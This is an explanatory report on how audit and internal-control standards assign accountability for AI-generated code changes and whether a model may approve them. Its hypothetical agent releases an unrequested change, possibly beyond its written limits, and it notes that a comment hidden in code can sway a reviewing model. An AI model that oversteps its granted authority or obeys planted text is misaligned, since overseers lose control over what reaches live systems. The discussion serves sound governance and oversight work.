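# Accountability for AI-Generated Changes under Audit and Internal Control Standards

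## How auditors check changes to a company's systems

Change management is the set of controls a company uses to decide which modifications to its software, configuration and infrastructure go live, and to record who made each decision. Auditors test these controls during the yearly audit of a listed company's financial controls, and for the report that a technology supplier commissions so that customers will trust it with their data. Companies built these controls for changes that people wrote. AI models now write many changes, and agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) can also run the tests and merge the result. An AI-generated change, meaning one that a model drafted wholly or largely, still has to pass through the company's change controls, and the auditor still has to find evidence that it did.

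### Why a software change matters to an auditor

A lender's program might multiply each loan balance by a rate from a table and post the result as interest income. If a developer edits the program and mistakenly makes it read the wrong column of the table, it will post the wrong interest on every loan from that night on, even though the accounting department has made no mistake. The Center for Audit Quality represents audit firms, and its *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) traces misstatements in accounts to mathematical errors, misapplied accounting rules and fraud. A change to a program can introduce any of the three, and the program then repeats the misstatement in every transaction it processes.

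The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US-listed companies. Its *AS 2110*, on assessing the risk of misstatement, requires auditors to understand risks that include unauthorized changes to programs, IT staff gaining more access than their duties call for, and failure to make changes the business needs. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls, gives an example of the last risk. A company designs an automated control on the assumption that a file will hold only positive amounts. When credits later appear in the file, the control stops working, even though nobody has changed it.

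Other changes expose data without affecting the accounts. One edited line in an access rule can open customer records to anyone with a web browser. A financial auditor may never look at the system that holds those records, because most financial audits cover only some of a company's systems (Center for Audit Quality, 2020). Within those systems, the auditor concentrates on access and changes to systems and data.

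### Who sets the rules and who gives the opinion

Listed companies must follow rules on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the controls meant to keep their accounts reliable. Congress imposed this duty in section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a), codified at *15 USC 7262*, requires management to assess in each annual report how effective those controls were at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give a separate opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the rules for companies, and auditors follow the PCAOB's standard AS 2201. The auditor's opinion covers a single date, but the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls had worked for long enough before it. If the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past the controls, the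 opinion must be adverse, even if the accounts are correct.

Only companies that the SEC classes as large accelerated or accelerated filers currently need the auditor's opinion, and "emerging growth" companies are exempt. These classes depend mainly on the market value of a company's publicly held shares. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to limit the requirement to large accelerated filers and to raise the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the share of public companies that are large accelerated filers would fall from 35.4% to 19.2%, though these companies would account for 93.5% of the total public float. An advisory council of audit committee members objected that the new threshold is too broad and called section 404(b) an important investor protection, according to the Center for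 Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026). Under the proposal, about four in five public companies would have no outside opinion on their ICFR, including their change controls. Their auditors would still have to consider IT risks when auditing the accounts.

The law does not spell out what good control looks like. SEC rules tell management to judge its controls against a recognized framework, the auditor must use the same one, and most US-listed companies choose COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body that five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives fund. It cannot compel anyone to use the framework and gives no opinions on companies. The framework has five components:

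- the control environment, which covers tone at the top, authority and responsibility;
- risk assessment;
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication;
- monitoring.

These five components contain seventeen principles. Change management falls under Principle 11, which covers general controls over technology. An organization can call its internal control effective only if the five components work together and every component and relevant principle is both "present" (it exists in the design) and "functioning" (it continues in daily operation). Under COSO, even effective internal control provides reasonable assurance rather than certainty, because people make mistakes, collude and override controls.

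SOC 2 applies to the other setting, that of a supplier and its customers. A SOC 2 report gives a certified public accounting firm's independent opinion on a service provider's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) include one for change management, CC8.1. Pressure to obtain a report comes mostly from customers. According to the IT auditor Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, it is the document that most online software companies, data centers and managed service providers are asked for during a sale. In a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a given date. In a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period. The AICPA aligned its criteria with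 the COSO framework in 2017, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, so one well-kept approval record can often serve both a SOC 2 examination and a financial audit.

### IT general controls, design and operation

A large company may rely on hundreds of automated controls, such as a program that blocks payments with no matching purchase order or one that rejects journal entries that do not balance. Testing these controls tells an auditor little if anyone could change the programs afterward. Their reliability therefore depends on IT general controls, which BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* divides into four domains: user access, program change, computer operations and program development. BDO holds that AI does not require a new domain.

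The dependence is explicit in a technique that the PCAOB calls benchmarking. An auditor tests an automated control once and records the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor may accept the control without repeating that test, but must still test the general controls over program changes, access and operations, find that they work, and confirm that nobody has altered the automated control since the first test. A report of program compilation dates can help show this. Benchmarking suits stable applications, especially purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter. It is much less useful for an application that receives dozens of changes a day, whether people or AI write them.

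Auditors test a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether they did follow it. For example, a company may require a second engineer to approve every change. If the repository lets authors approve their own work, the control is poorly designed. If the policy and settings are sound but an administrator turned off the approval rule for a week, the control failed in operation. The PCAOB also counts it as a failure in operation when the person performing the control lacks the authority or competence to perform it effectively. An approval from someone who could not have understood the change is therefore inadequate, even if the system recorded it properly.

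The same distinction applies to reports on a company's suppliers. When a payroll or billing provider's systems feed the company's accounts, the company's auditor may use another auditor's report on that provider. But a report that covers only the controls placed in operation, with no tests of how they performed, provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

### One change, from request to audit

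Return to the lender. In March its loan department introduces a product whose rate resets every quarter, and the interest program cannot handle it.

The head of loan accounting opens a ticket that describes the need, names the affected system and authorizes the work. A developer writes the new calculation on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Automated tests run. A second developer reads the change, asks why it rounds to two decimal places, gets an answer and approves it. The shared branch is "protected", so the platform blocks the merge until the review and the required checks have passed. Someone from loan accounting then runs the new version in a test environment on twenty loans whose interest the department has calculated by hand, and signs off on the results. A release manager approves deployment, the deployment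 tool installs the new version and logs the time, and loan accounting compares the first night's postings with its forecast.

This sequence separates duties, meaning that no one person can both make a change and put it into effect unchecked. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarizes the SOC 2 rule: no one can approve or test their own work. The sequence also gives auditors people to question. Kainan and Hershman (2026) stress in *Agentic process evidence* that, under controls built for human authors, a commit (a saved change to the code) carries an author's name, and a review involves a colleague who can later explain what they did and why. The two write for JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools and so has an interest in the problem, but their description of ordinary practice is hard to dispute.

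The auditor arrives in September and starts with a list of the changes made since January. The list comes from the system that releases changes, because the IT department's tickets would omit the most worrying changes, those released without a ticket. The auditor watches an employee run the query, then checks that the list is complete by looking in it for a few recently modified files from the live system. If the list has 1,400 changes, the auditor might draw a random sample of 40. AS 2201 does not set a sample size, but the auditor needs more evidence when the control carries more risk. That risk depends on factors such as how often the control operates, how much judgment it requires, and whether the account has a history of errors.

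For each of the 40 the auditor opens the ticket, the pull request and the deployment log, and checks several things:

- that someone with the authority to request the change did so;
- that the approver was not the author;
- that the tests passed, and that someone looked into any that failed;
- that approval came before deployment, by the systems' own timestamps;
- that the version deployed is the version approved.

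This is inspection of documents. The PCAOB ranks it above observing staff at work and above inquiry, which is never sufficient alone, but below re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. To re-perform the control on a protected branch, the auditor might try to merge an unapproved change from a test account, and would then want to know who can turn the protection off.

Suppose that one change in the sample was approved the day after it went live. A control can count as effective despite a deviation, so the auditor finds out the cause, reassesses the control's risk and may test more items. The change calculated interest correctly, but an auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Because September is not year-end, the auditor must also decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months.

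### Changes made by an AI and changes made to one

If the developer in this story had been a coding agent, the change would have been made by an AI, but the product would still be ordinary program code that a person can read and that works the same way until somebody changes it again. The lender may also use a language model to match incoming payments to loans. Moving that tool to a newer model version, rewording its prompt, or lowering the confidence score at which a match posts without human review would be a change to an AI. Any of these changes could alter the result for any incoming payment, even if the lender's own code stays the same.

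Both kinds of change need control, and a control over one does not automatically cover the other. A reviewer who reads every pull request will not notice that a supplier updated the matching model overnight. BDO therefore extends the four domains of IT general controls to models, the data pipelines that feed them, the software that coordinates them, and agents. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) calls for controlling prompts and thresholds as rigorously as other controlled settings. Some companies will first have to find the AI, because suppliers now embed it in everyday accounting systems. The Center for Audit Quality warns of "invisible AI" in these systems influencing financial reporting. The coding agent can also undergo both kinds of change. If someone replaces the model inside it, every later change in effect has a new author, although the name on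 the commits may stay the same.

It is difficult to estimate how many of the 1,400 changes on an auditor's list would come from a model. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous fall. A year earlier Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories. Kainan and Hershman, who cite both figures, caution that "these are not the same measurements" and that neither is an industry consensus. Both figures also describe code, whereas an auditor samples changes, and one change can contain a single line or ten thousand.

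## Why the standards hold people accountable and not models

Being accountable for a control means having to explain it to someone entitled to ask, having the authority to correct it, and bearing consequences when it fails. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes a relationship in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A listed company's forums include its audit committee, its outside auditor and the SEC. Internal control adds the authority to correct, because someone who can explain a failed control but can't change it can't fix the problem.

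In everyday speech, "accountable" can also mean that someone caused an error, performed a task or is legally liable. Suppose the lender's coding agent writes the new interest calculation so that it applies each quarter's rate a day early. The agent caused the error, and the developer who reviewed the change missed it. The head of loan accounting is accountable because she owns the control over changes to interest calculations. She must tell the auditor how the error got through, and she can hold back releases until the team has fixed the process. She would have to explain the error even if it had cost nobody anything. The lender is legally liable to the borrowers it overcharged, and it might owe them refunds even if every employee had been careful.

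### What executives sign

Under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, two officers normally certify each annual and quarterly report. The statute directs the SEC to require the principal executive and financial officers, "or persons performing similar functions", to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material untruth or omission (GPO, 2010). According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes the US Code, they must also state that they are responsible for internal controls, that they designed those controls to bring material information to light, and that they evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. SEC rules have since moved the evaluation to the end of the reporting period.

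The words about the officer's knowledge qualify the statements about the accounts but not the statement of responsibility for controls. A chief financial officer who truthfully says she did not know an agent had altered the interest program is still responsible for the controls that should have brought the change to her attention. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a note by the law firm Carter Ledyard, adds that once the two officers have certified their evaluation of the company's procedures, they will find it difficult to disclaim knowledge of what the company disclosed.

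The SEC's prescribed wording lets officers certify that others designed the controls under their supervision, so a chief executive need not know how to protect a code branch. The officers also certify that the report discloses any change in the latest quarter that has materially affected internal control over financial reporting, or is reasonably likely to. A company that starts letting AI agents merge changes to its ledger software will at least have to consider whether this is such a change.

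Section 906 adds criminal penalties. According to CustomsMobile's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, the chief executive and chief financial officer must attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements, certifying that the report fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, according to Core2Learn's *Sarbanes-Oxley requires the following*. For a willful false certification, the statute raises the maximums to $5 million and twenty years. Both offenses require knowledge, so an officer who signs while honestly unaware of a faulty AI-generated change commits neither. But under stock exchange rules that took effect in 2023, a listed company that restates its accounts must generally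 recover executives' excess incentive pay, regardless of who caused the error.

Section 404(a) requires management, as a body, to state in its yearly assessment that it is responsible for adequate controls. Under a note in the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, management is likewise responsible for establishing, maintaining and assessing the controls. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would release some companies from the auditor's opinion, but they would still need officers' certifications and management's assessment.

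### From the board to a named owner

The COSO framework sets out responsibility for internal control below the two top signatories, so an auditor can tell whom to ask about a particular control. Under Principle 2, a board independent of management oversees internal control. Under Principle 3, management sets reporting lines, authority and responsibility. Principle 5 requires the organization to hold individuals accountable for their part in internal control. A supplier seeking a SOC 2 report has to meet these principles too.

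COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI applies each principle to AI systems. The board must be able to see where the company uses AI and at what risk, and oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and direct corrective action. Each tool or platform should have a named owner who has "both the authority to make necessary changes and the accountability for their outcomes". The guidance also ties performance objectives to results such as accuracy and compliance, and calls for clear consequences for misuse or negligent oversight. An owner can therefore be at fault for supervising an agent badly, even if they never gave it an instruction.

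COSO recommends a responsibility matrix, such as a RACI chart, for prompts, retrieval data and similar assets. The chart shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, and whom to consult and inform. The guidance does not cover where an agent would go on the chart. An agent that writes code could reasonably be listed among those doing the task, but the accountable party needs the authority that COSO requires of an owner.

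COSO is less consistent about how specifically the owner must be named. Its sample inventory entry for an invoice-reading tool lists the owner as "AP Ops", apparently the accounts payable operations team. A team is a poor answer when an auditor asks who was responsible, because each member can assume that another was watching. A company that applied the principle more strictly than this example does would record a job title and the person who currently holds it.

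The United Kingdom places the duty on the board collectively. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council revised in 2024, the board must monitor the company's risk management and internal control framework, review it at least once a year, and declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also describe any material controls that were not effective and what it has done or proposes to do about them. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so most companies with calendar financial years will publish their first declarations in 2027.

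Provision 29 is broader than section 404 in that it covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. The Council's guidance lists new technologies, including AI, as an example of a risk whose controls may be material. Enforcement is weaker because companies may depart from the Code if they explain why, no auditor has to give an opinion on the declaration, and the Code has no equivalent of section 906. Even so, a group of identifiable directors must make the declaration.

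### Auditors who use AI themselves

Auditors work under a parallel rule. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit (AS 1000)* makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team and for determining that sufficient evidence supports the significant judgments. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The PCAOB's *AS 1201*, on supervision, is also in force and lets the partner seek help from team members, but their help "does not replace or reduce" the partner's own responsibility.

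Neither standard mentions AI, so audit firms have set their own policies. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that firms told its staff that a team member who uses generative AI is still responsible for the results and documentation of the work, and that supervisors should review it as diligently as any other work. These policies are not PCAOB rules, but inspectors have since enforced something similar. According to an overview of the 2026 rules from CalCPA, California's society of accountants, inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to detect unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm or evaluated false positives. The firms were deficient even where the output was correct, because they could not show the basis for it.

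QC 1000, the PCAOB's standard on a firm's quality control, takes effect on December 15, 2026, after an earlier postponement. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved amendments to the standard on November 2 and left the effective date unchanged. The amendments, which the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September, let a firm divide certain quality control roles among several people or assign them to people outside the firm. They widen the choice of people who may hold these roles but do not open the roles to software.

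### The argument, premise by premise

Most of these texts predate coding agents, and none of them sets out a case against accountable machines. The case that best fits them runs as follows:

1. Someone must be accountable for every control on which the company relies.
2. An accountable party must be able to answer for the control, face sanctions and put things right.
3. A model can do none of these in the sense the standards require.
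4. Therefore a person or an organization must be accountable.

The standards themselves assign accountability to people, and they do so for a practical reason. COSO's Principle 17 requires the organization to report each deficiency to those responsible for correcting it. If no one is responsible for correcting a control's deficiencies, the organization has no one to report them to.

The sanctions in the second premise need not punish honest mistakes. COSO's examples of accountability include performance reviews, retraining and escalation when someone repeatedly violates a control. Some engineers would dispute including sanctions at all, since many software teams hold "blameless" reviews after an outage on the theory that people who fear punishment hide what they know. But COSO's measures are compatible with a blameless review of a single incident, as long as somebody has to act on what the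 review finds.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and some parts of that premise are stronger than others. A model can explain a piece of code, and may do it better than a tired developer would. But an auditor also wants to know why the company accepted the change, what it knew at the time, and who weighed the risk. If the auditor asks a model in September about a change from March, the model, which may be a newer version by then, generates a new account that may not match what led to the change. The model also has no duty to the auditor to answer truthfully.

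The argument for holding people accountable, and not models, is strongest for sanctions. A company can restrict an agent's access, retrain the model or switch it off. These steps may improve its behavior, but a person has to decide on them. The model has no salary, license or liberty to lose, and any fine falls on the company.

Correcting problems is the part of accountability that an agent is least able to fulfill. An agent can revert a faulty change in seconds, but correcting a control may mean stopping a product launch, paying for more reviewers, or telling the audit committee that last quarter's figures are wrong. A company could permit an agent to do some of this, but whoever gives that permission can withdraw it and so keeps the final authority.

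The third premise therefore depends mainly on how law and employment work, and only slightly on how capable models are. A much better model would explain and repair more, but it would still hold no office from which a board could remove it. Legislators could change that by giving AI systems some legal standing and assets, but none of the standards discussed here does so.

The conclusion does not specify which person or organization is accountable. A company meets the second premise because it can pay a fine and sign a contract. But it can answer an auditor's questions only through people, so the US rules also apply to signing officers, control owners and engagement partners.

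### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the most serious reason to distrust this conclusion in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the technological system, and this protects the system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the early blame went to the operators who had relied on that light.

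A developer who must approve sixty AI-generated changes a day is in a similar position. The company gets a human name on each record, and that person is blamed if the change fails. Heavier penalties could make this worse. In August 2024 the SEC approved an amended PCAOB rule that allows individuals to be disciplined for negligently contributing to their firm's violations. The old rule required recklessness. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2024) asked whether the stricter standard would lead some people to avoid quality control roles. If people avoided becoming control owners for the same reason, the careful candidates might be the first to decline.

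The other objection starts from the opposite problem, that nobody gets the blame. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. An AI-generated change has more contributors than most. A supplier trained the model, a platform team connected it to the repository, a product manager described the task, a developer approved the result and a release manager released it. Each of them can blame another contributor, and may be right to do so.

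The remedy for both problems is to make accountability follow authority over the system. Whoever could have set the limits, slowed the flow of changes, chosen another model or turned the agent off should be accountable. For the developer with sixty approvals a day, that is probably the manager who set the pace. Existing standards support this reading. The PCAOB's test of authority and competence makes the overloaded approval a failure of the company's control, and COSO warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure". A PCAOB board member suggested the same shift for auditors in a fall 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, which raised the question of keeping a human in the loop, "or possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead".

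Audit work has also long been divided among many people, and an engagement partner may have dozens of assistants in several countries. Law360's *PCAOB Case Expands Legal Exposure For Audit Failures* describes a PCAOB decision under which the partner cannot limit liability to the work he or she personally performed. The partner has final responsibility throughout. If the partner finds shortcomings, he or she must direct the assistants to fix them or do the necessary work personally. The assistants are still accountable for their own tasks.

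This remedy works less well when authority is divided within a company. The owner of a coding agent may be able to switch it off but have no say over the deadlines that make doing so impractical. With a supplier's model, the owner can choose the version, test it and stop using it, but cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. It would be fair to hold the owner accountable only for the choices they could actually make. Whoever set the deadlines or decided to depend on the supplier is accountable for the rest. If no one can say who that was, the company has a problem under Principle 3 even before a change goes wrong.

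### Three hard cases

When a developer approves an AI-generated change without reading it, the platform still records a reviewer, a time and a passing set of tests, so the file looks complete. The developer is accountable for that approval, even if the change turns out to be correct, because they claimed a review that never took place and were free to refuse. A single skipped review may go no further than the developer's manager, but if the whole team approves changes within seconds of receiving them, the owner of the review control should have noticed and must either reduce the volume of changes or find another control.

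At 2:40 a.m. an alert reports that the lender's payment service is slow. An agent raises a connection limit, runs the tests and releases the change, though no one opened a ticket or asked for it. The search for a requester should start with the person who decided, perhaps months earlier, that the agent could respond to alerts. If that person had the authority to decide this and wrote down which settings the agent could alter and by how much, the change rests at least on a human decision, though a standard may not accept such advance permission as approval. If the agent went beyond its written limits, the change was unauthorized, and the owner must explain why the agent's access allowed more than the limits did. If there were no written limits and no owner, questions about the change go to the manager who let the agent into the live system.

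The third agent's listed owner resigned in June. The agent has merged 300 changes since then, and in September the auditor finds her name still in the inventory. She may agree to answer questions about decisions she made before she left, but she has no authority over anything the agent did afterward, and the company cannot discipline her for it. Section 302 avoids this problem for executives by attaching the duty to the office. Whoever performs the functions of chief financial officer when the report is due must sign, even if that person arrived a month ago and inherited every control. A company can treat its agents the same way by assigning ownership to a post, recording who holds it and from what date, and passing ownership to the holder's manager whenever the post is empty. It is convenient to check for agents a departing employee owned when closing that person's accounts. Nobody did so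 here, so her former manager is accountable for the 300 changes and may not have known that the agent existed.

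## Whether a standard lets a model approve a change

A company can make a person accountable for every change to its systems and still let a model approve the changes. The head of loan accounting owns the control over the lender's interest calculations, but she does not read each pull request. Whether the reviewer who approves them must be human depends on what approval means in the relevant standard, not on who owns the control.

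### Authorizing, reviewing, approving and executing

People use "approve" for several different acts. Authorizing a change means permitting the work to begin, reviewing it means examining the result, approving it means deciding that the result may go live, and executing it means putting it into the live system. For the lender's new interest calculation, the head of loan accounting authorized the work, a second developer reviewed the code, a release manager approved deployment, and a tool executed it. Code platforms blur reviewing and approving, because the button a reviewer presses after reading a change is usually labeled "approve" and also satisfies the rule that must be met before the change can be merged.

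Under WaTech's *Change Management Policy* (2024), which covers Washington State agencies, the approver decides whether a change is fit to proceed by examining the evidence in the change request. That evidence might consist more of test results and a risk assessment than of the code itself. The policy keeps the approver separate from those who may request and implement changes. An agency short of staff may combine requesting and implementing if it documents other safeguards, but it must still keep the approver separate.

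An approver must also be able to refuse. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control*, based on a widely used federal control, has the university review each proposed change and then approve or disapprove it after considering its effect on security. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, likewise lists authorization or approval as one duty and verification as another. A model that comments on a pull request is therefore reviewing it, and becomes an approver only when its decision can release or block the change.

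HiComply, a compliance-software company, says in its summary that CC8.1 calls for authorization before development starts. The agent that raised a connection limit at 2:40 a.m. had at most this kind of authorization, which someone had granted months earlier. Unless passing tests can count as a decision, nobody decided that night that the finished change was fit to go live.

### What CC8.1 requires

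G5 Cybersecurity's *COSO* reproduces the one-sentence SOC 2 criterion for change management. The criterion covers changes to software, procedures, data and infrastructure, and lists what "the entity" does with them, from authorizing and designing a change to testing, approving and implementing it. The entity is the organization as a whole, and reviewing is not on the list.

Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, characteristics that help a company and its auditor judge whether the controls are good enough. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* gives the one on approval: "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation." It places approval before implementation but does not mention a person, let alone a second person.

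AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) doesn't specify who must approve a change, which leaves room for a model without endorsing one. Other parts of the criteria do mention people. Environmental threats to a system are reviewed by the individuals responsible for managing it, and management reviews methods of collecting personal information before the company uses them. This contrast is weak evidence that the AICPA left the approver open on purpose, because the text predates models that could read a pull request and the AICPA probably assumed a human approver.

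The rule that no one may approve or test their own work, which Wolf & Company drew from the 2022 revision, is also a point of focus, not part of the criterion. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a supplier's controls need not address every point. The supplier and its auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same automated approval.

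Some audit firms have a stricter reading. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review* describes separation of duties as ensuring that at least two individuals take part in every code change. The firm lists four common methods: platform-enforced peer review, enforced release approval, a full split between developers and operations staff, and alerts on code changes and deployments. A supplier that let a model both write and approve a change would have to identify the two individuals to such an auditor.

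A company's own policy can be stricter still. If the lender's policy requires a second engineer to approve every change, a model's approval is a deviation from the control, even if CC8.1 would have allowed a different policy. The lender has to rewrite the control before it turns on automated approval, and the auditor will then test the new version.

The rules for auditing financial controls also leave room for a model to approve a change. Section 404 does not mention code or approvals, and AS 2201 does not require a human to approve program changes. An auditor could treat the model as an automated control, to which the PCAOB's test of authority and competence does not clearly apply. The auditor could instead apply the test to whoever configured the model.

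### PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data. It is more explicit about people than CC8.1, but only when code is reviewed manually. Requirement 6.2.3 makes an organization review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release, and a note allows manual review, automated review or both. Under Requirement 6.2.3.1, an organization that reviews code manually must have someone other than the author do it, and that person must know both code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must then also review and approve the change before release. Another note defines management here as an individual with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

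A manual review under 6.2.3.1 therefore requires a human reviewer and a human release approver, neither of whom can be the author. A company that relies wholly on automated review falls outside 6.2.3.1. Oddly, the strictest language about people applies only to companies that have already chosen to use them. An assessor might object that "automated" meant scanning tools that apply fixed rules, and the text gives no definition that would settle whether the term covers a language model.

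Even when a change skips manual review, Requirement 6.5.1 calls for documented approval by "authorized parties" for every change to a live system in scope. It again leaves open whether software can be an authorized party. Requirement 6.5.4, on separating roles between development and live environments, suggests that approvers should be people. In the text that the compliance service SECURITM reproduces, its objective is to define job roles and accountability to reduce unauthorized or inappropriate actions. A small team may let one person hold several roles if additional procedures still provide accountability, for example by giving a developer who is also an administrator a separate account with fewer privileges for the live system.

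Certification bodies use the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 to assess how organizations manage information security. Control 8.32 in its Annex A requires change management procedures for information systems and the facilities that process information. Control 5.3, also in Annex A, requires organizations to segregate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility. Neither control mentions a reviewer, a second person or a pull request. An organization selects its controls through a risk assessment and may leave one out if it can justify doing so.

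The more specific companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, includes authorization among the steps of change management and gives initiating, approving and executing a change as an example of duties that may need separating. It suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision for small organizations that cannot separate them. A certification auditor would thus expect the lender to explain why a model's approval is independent of the model that wrote the change, but no sentence in 27001 forbids a model from approving it.

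None of these texts requires a person to approve every change. PCI DSS comes closest, but a company can avoid its clearest requirement by automating the review.

### The AICPA's proposed criteria

The AICPA is revising the criteria that contain CC8.1. Its SOC 2 Working Group published a draft in late October 2026 and is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, with earlier adoption allowed. Until a company adopts them, the current wording of CC8.1 governs its report.

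The draft reorganizes the criteria, merges overlapping ones and adds points of focus on AI. Umesh lists governance of AI, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and risks from automated decisions. The list does not include who may approve a change. The closest items are governance and automated decisions, since a model that releases changes makes automated decisions. Prompt manipulation also matters once a model reads text that someone else wrote. All of these are points of focus, so unless the AICPA changes how they work, a supplier could meet the criteria without addressing each one.

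A second draft followed in November. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also seeking comment on the criteria for describing a supplier's system in a SOC 2 report. Customers rely on this description to learn how the supplier's controls work. A customer who reads that "all changes require approval" would want to know if software gave a fifth of the approvals.

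The text is not yet final, but KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training session, already lists a supplier's use of AI in development and in operating controls among the factors that can affect a SOC examination.

### Three positions on approval

The engineering blog tianpan.co argues at length that approval attests that a person understood the change. It says that SOC 2 and the rules for card and health data all rest on the assumption that the approver understood the code, and that a review is valuable because it creates a chain of human accountability. The blog overstates what the texts require. It quotes a sentence about authorized personnel reviewing all code changes as a requirement of CC6.1 and CC8.1, but the sentence does not appear in CC8.1. It also attributes to section 404 a ban on one person both developing and deploying code. The argument is sounder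 as a description of what many auditors expect, and it is consistent with Sensiba's insistence on two individuals.

The blog recommends that reviewers stop pretending to have followed all the logic and record what they did check: whether the change stayed within the expected components, how it connects to other systems, and whether it follows the required access patterns. This would make the file more honest, but it weakens the blog's position, because it concedes that a person can responsibly approve a change without fully understanding it.

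On a second view, approval is a controlled decision, and software may make it under rules that people own. Intercom, a customer-service software company, defends this view in its post *AI is approving our pull requests*. It argues that "the 'who' may change, but the 'what' doesn't," meaning that an auditor should expect the same evidence whoever approved the change.

*Separation of Duties in IT and DevOps*, by the consulting firm Eliassen Group, offers an older precedent. It considers how a developer could be allowed to release their own code, and proposes having a script release it after independent people have reviewed the script. But approval is still a manual step that triggers the script, so the precedent covers only execution. A script also does the same thing every time, and a reviewer can read it in advance. A model may decide differently on two similar changes, and a comment hidden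 in the code might change its decision, so people can read and approve all of the model's instructions without knowing which changes it will let through.

The third position is that a model may approve only low-risk changes. IT departments have long worked this way with what the ITIL service-management guidance calls standard changes, which are routine, well understood and authorized in advance. Intercom comes close to this position in practice, since its agent refuses any pull request that is too large, complex or broad. But the company argues for going further, mentioning a goal of having AI approve more than half of its pull requests and writing that AI-driven change management can exceed the standards set by human processes. Someone also has to decide what counts as low risk, and if the model does, it sets the limits of its own authority.

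*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from L0 to L5, partly by what a person still approves. At L4, a person approves the finished outcome, such as a pull request. At L5, a person approves only the policies that govern the agent and exceptions to them. On this scale, the first position allows levels up to L4. The second accepts L5's form of approval even for agents that, unlike those at L5, do not start tasks on their own.

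Approval can serve to catch mistakes or to make somebody accountable for a change, and a model's skill matters only for the first purpose. Under the standards, accountability follows authority over a control, and the owner of an approval rule has that authority without reading each change. The case for a human approver therefore depends mostly on catching mistakes. For that purpose, the better reviewer should approve the change, and evidence can show whether that is a person or a model. Intercom has published some data on this.

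### Intercom's automated approvals

Intercom reports that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases. AI evaluates about 60% of all pull requests and approves just over 19% with no human reviewer. The company releases code hundreds of times a day, and a merged change takes an average of 12 minutes to reach live systems. It automated approval because people could not keep up and it feared they would start clicking "approve" after a glance.

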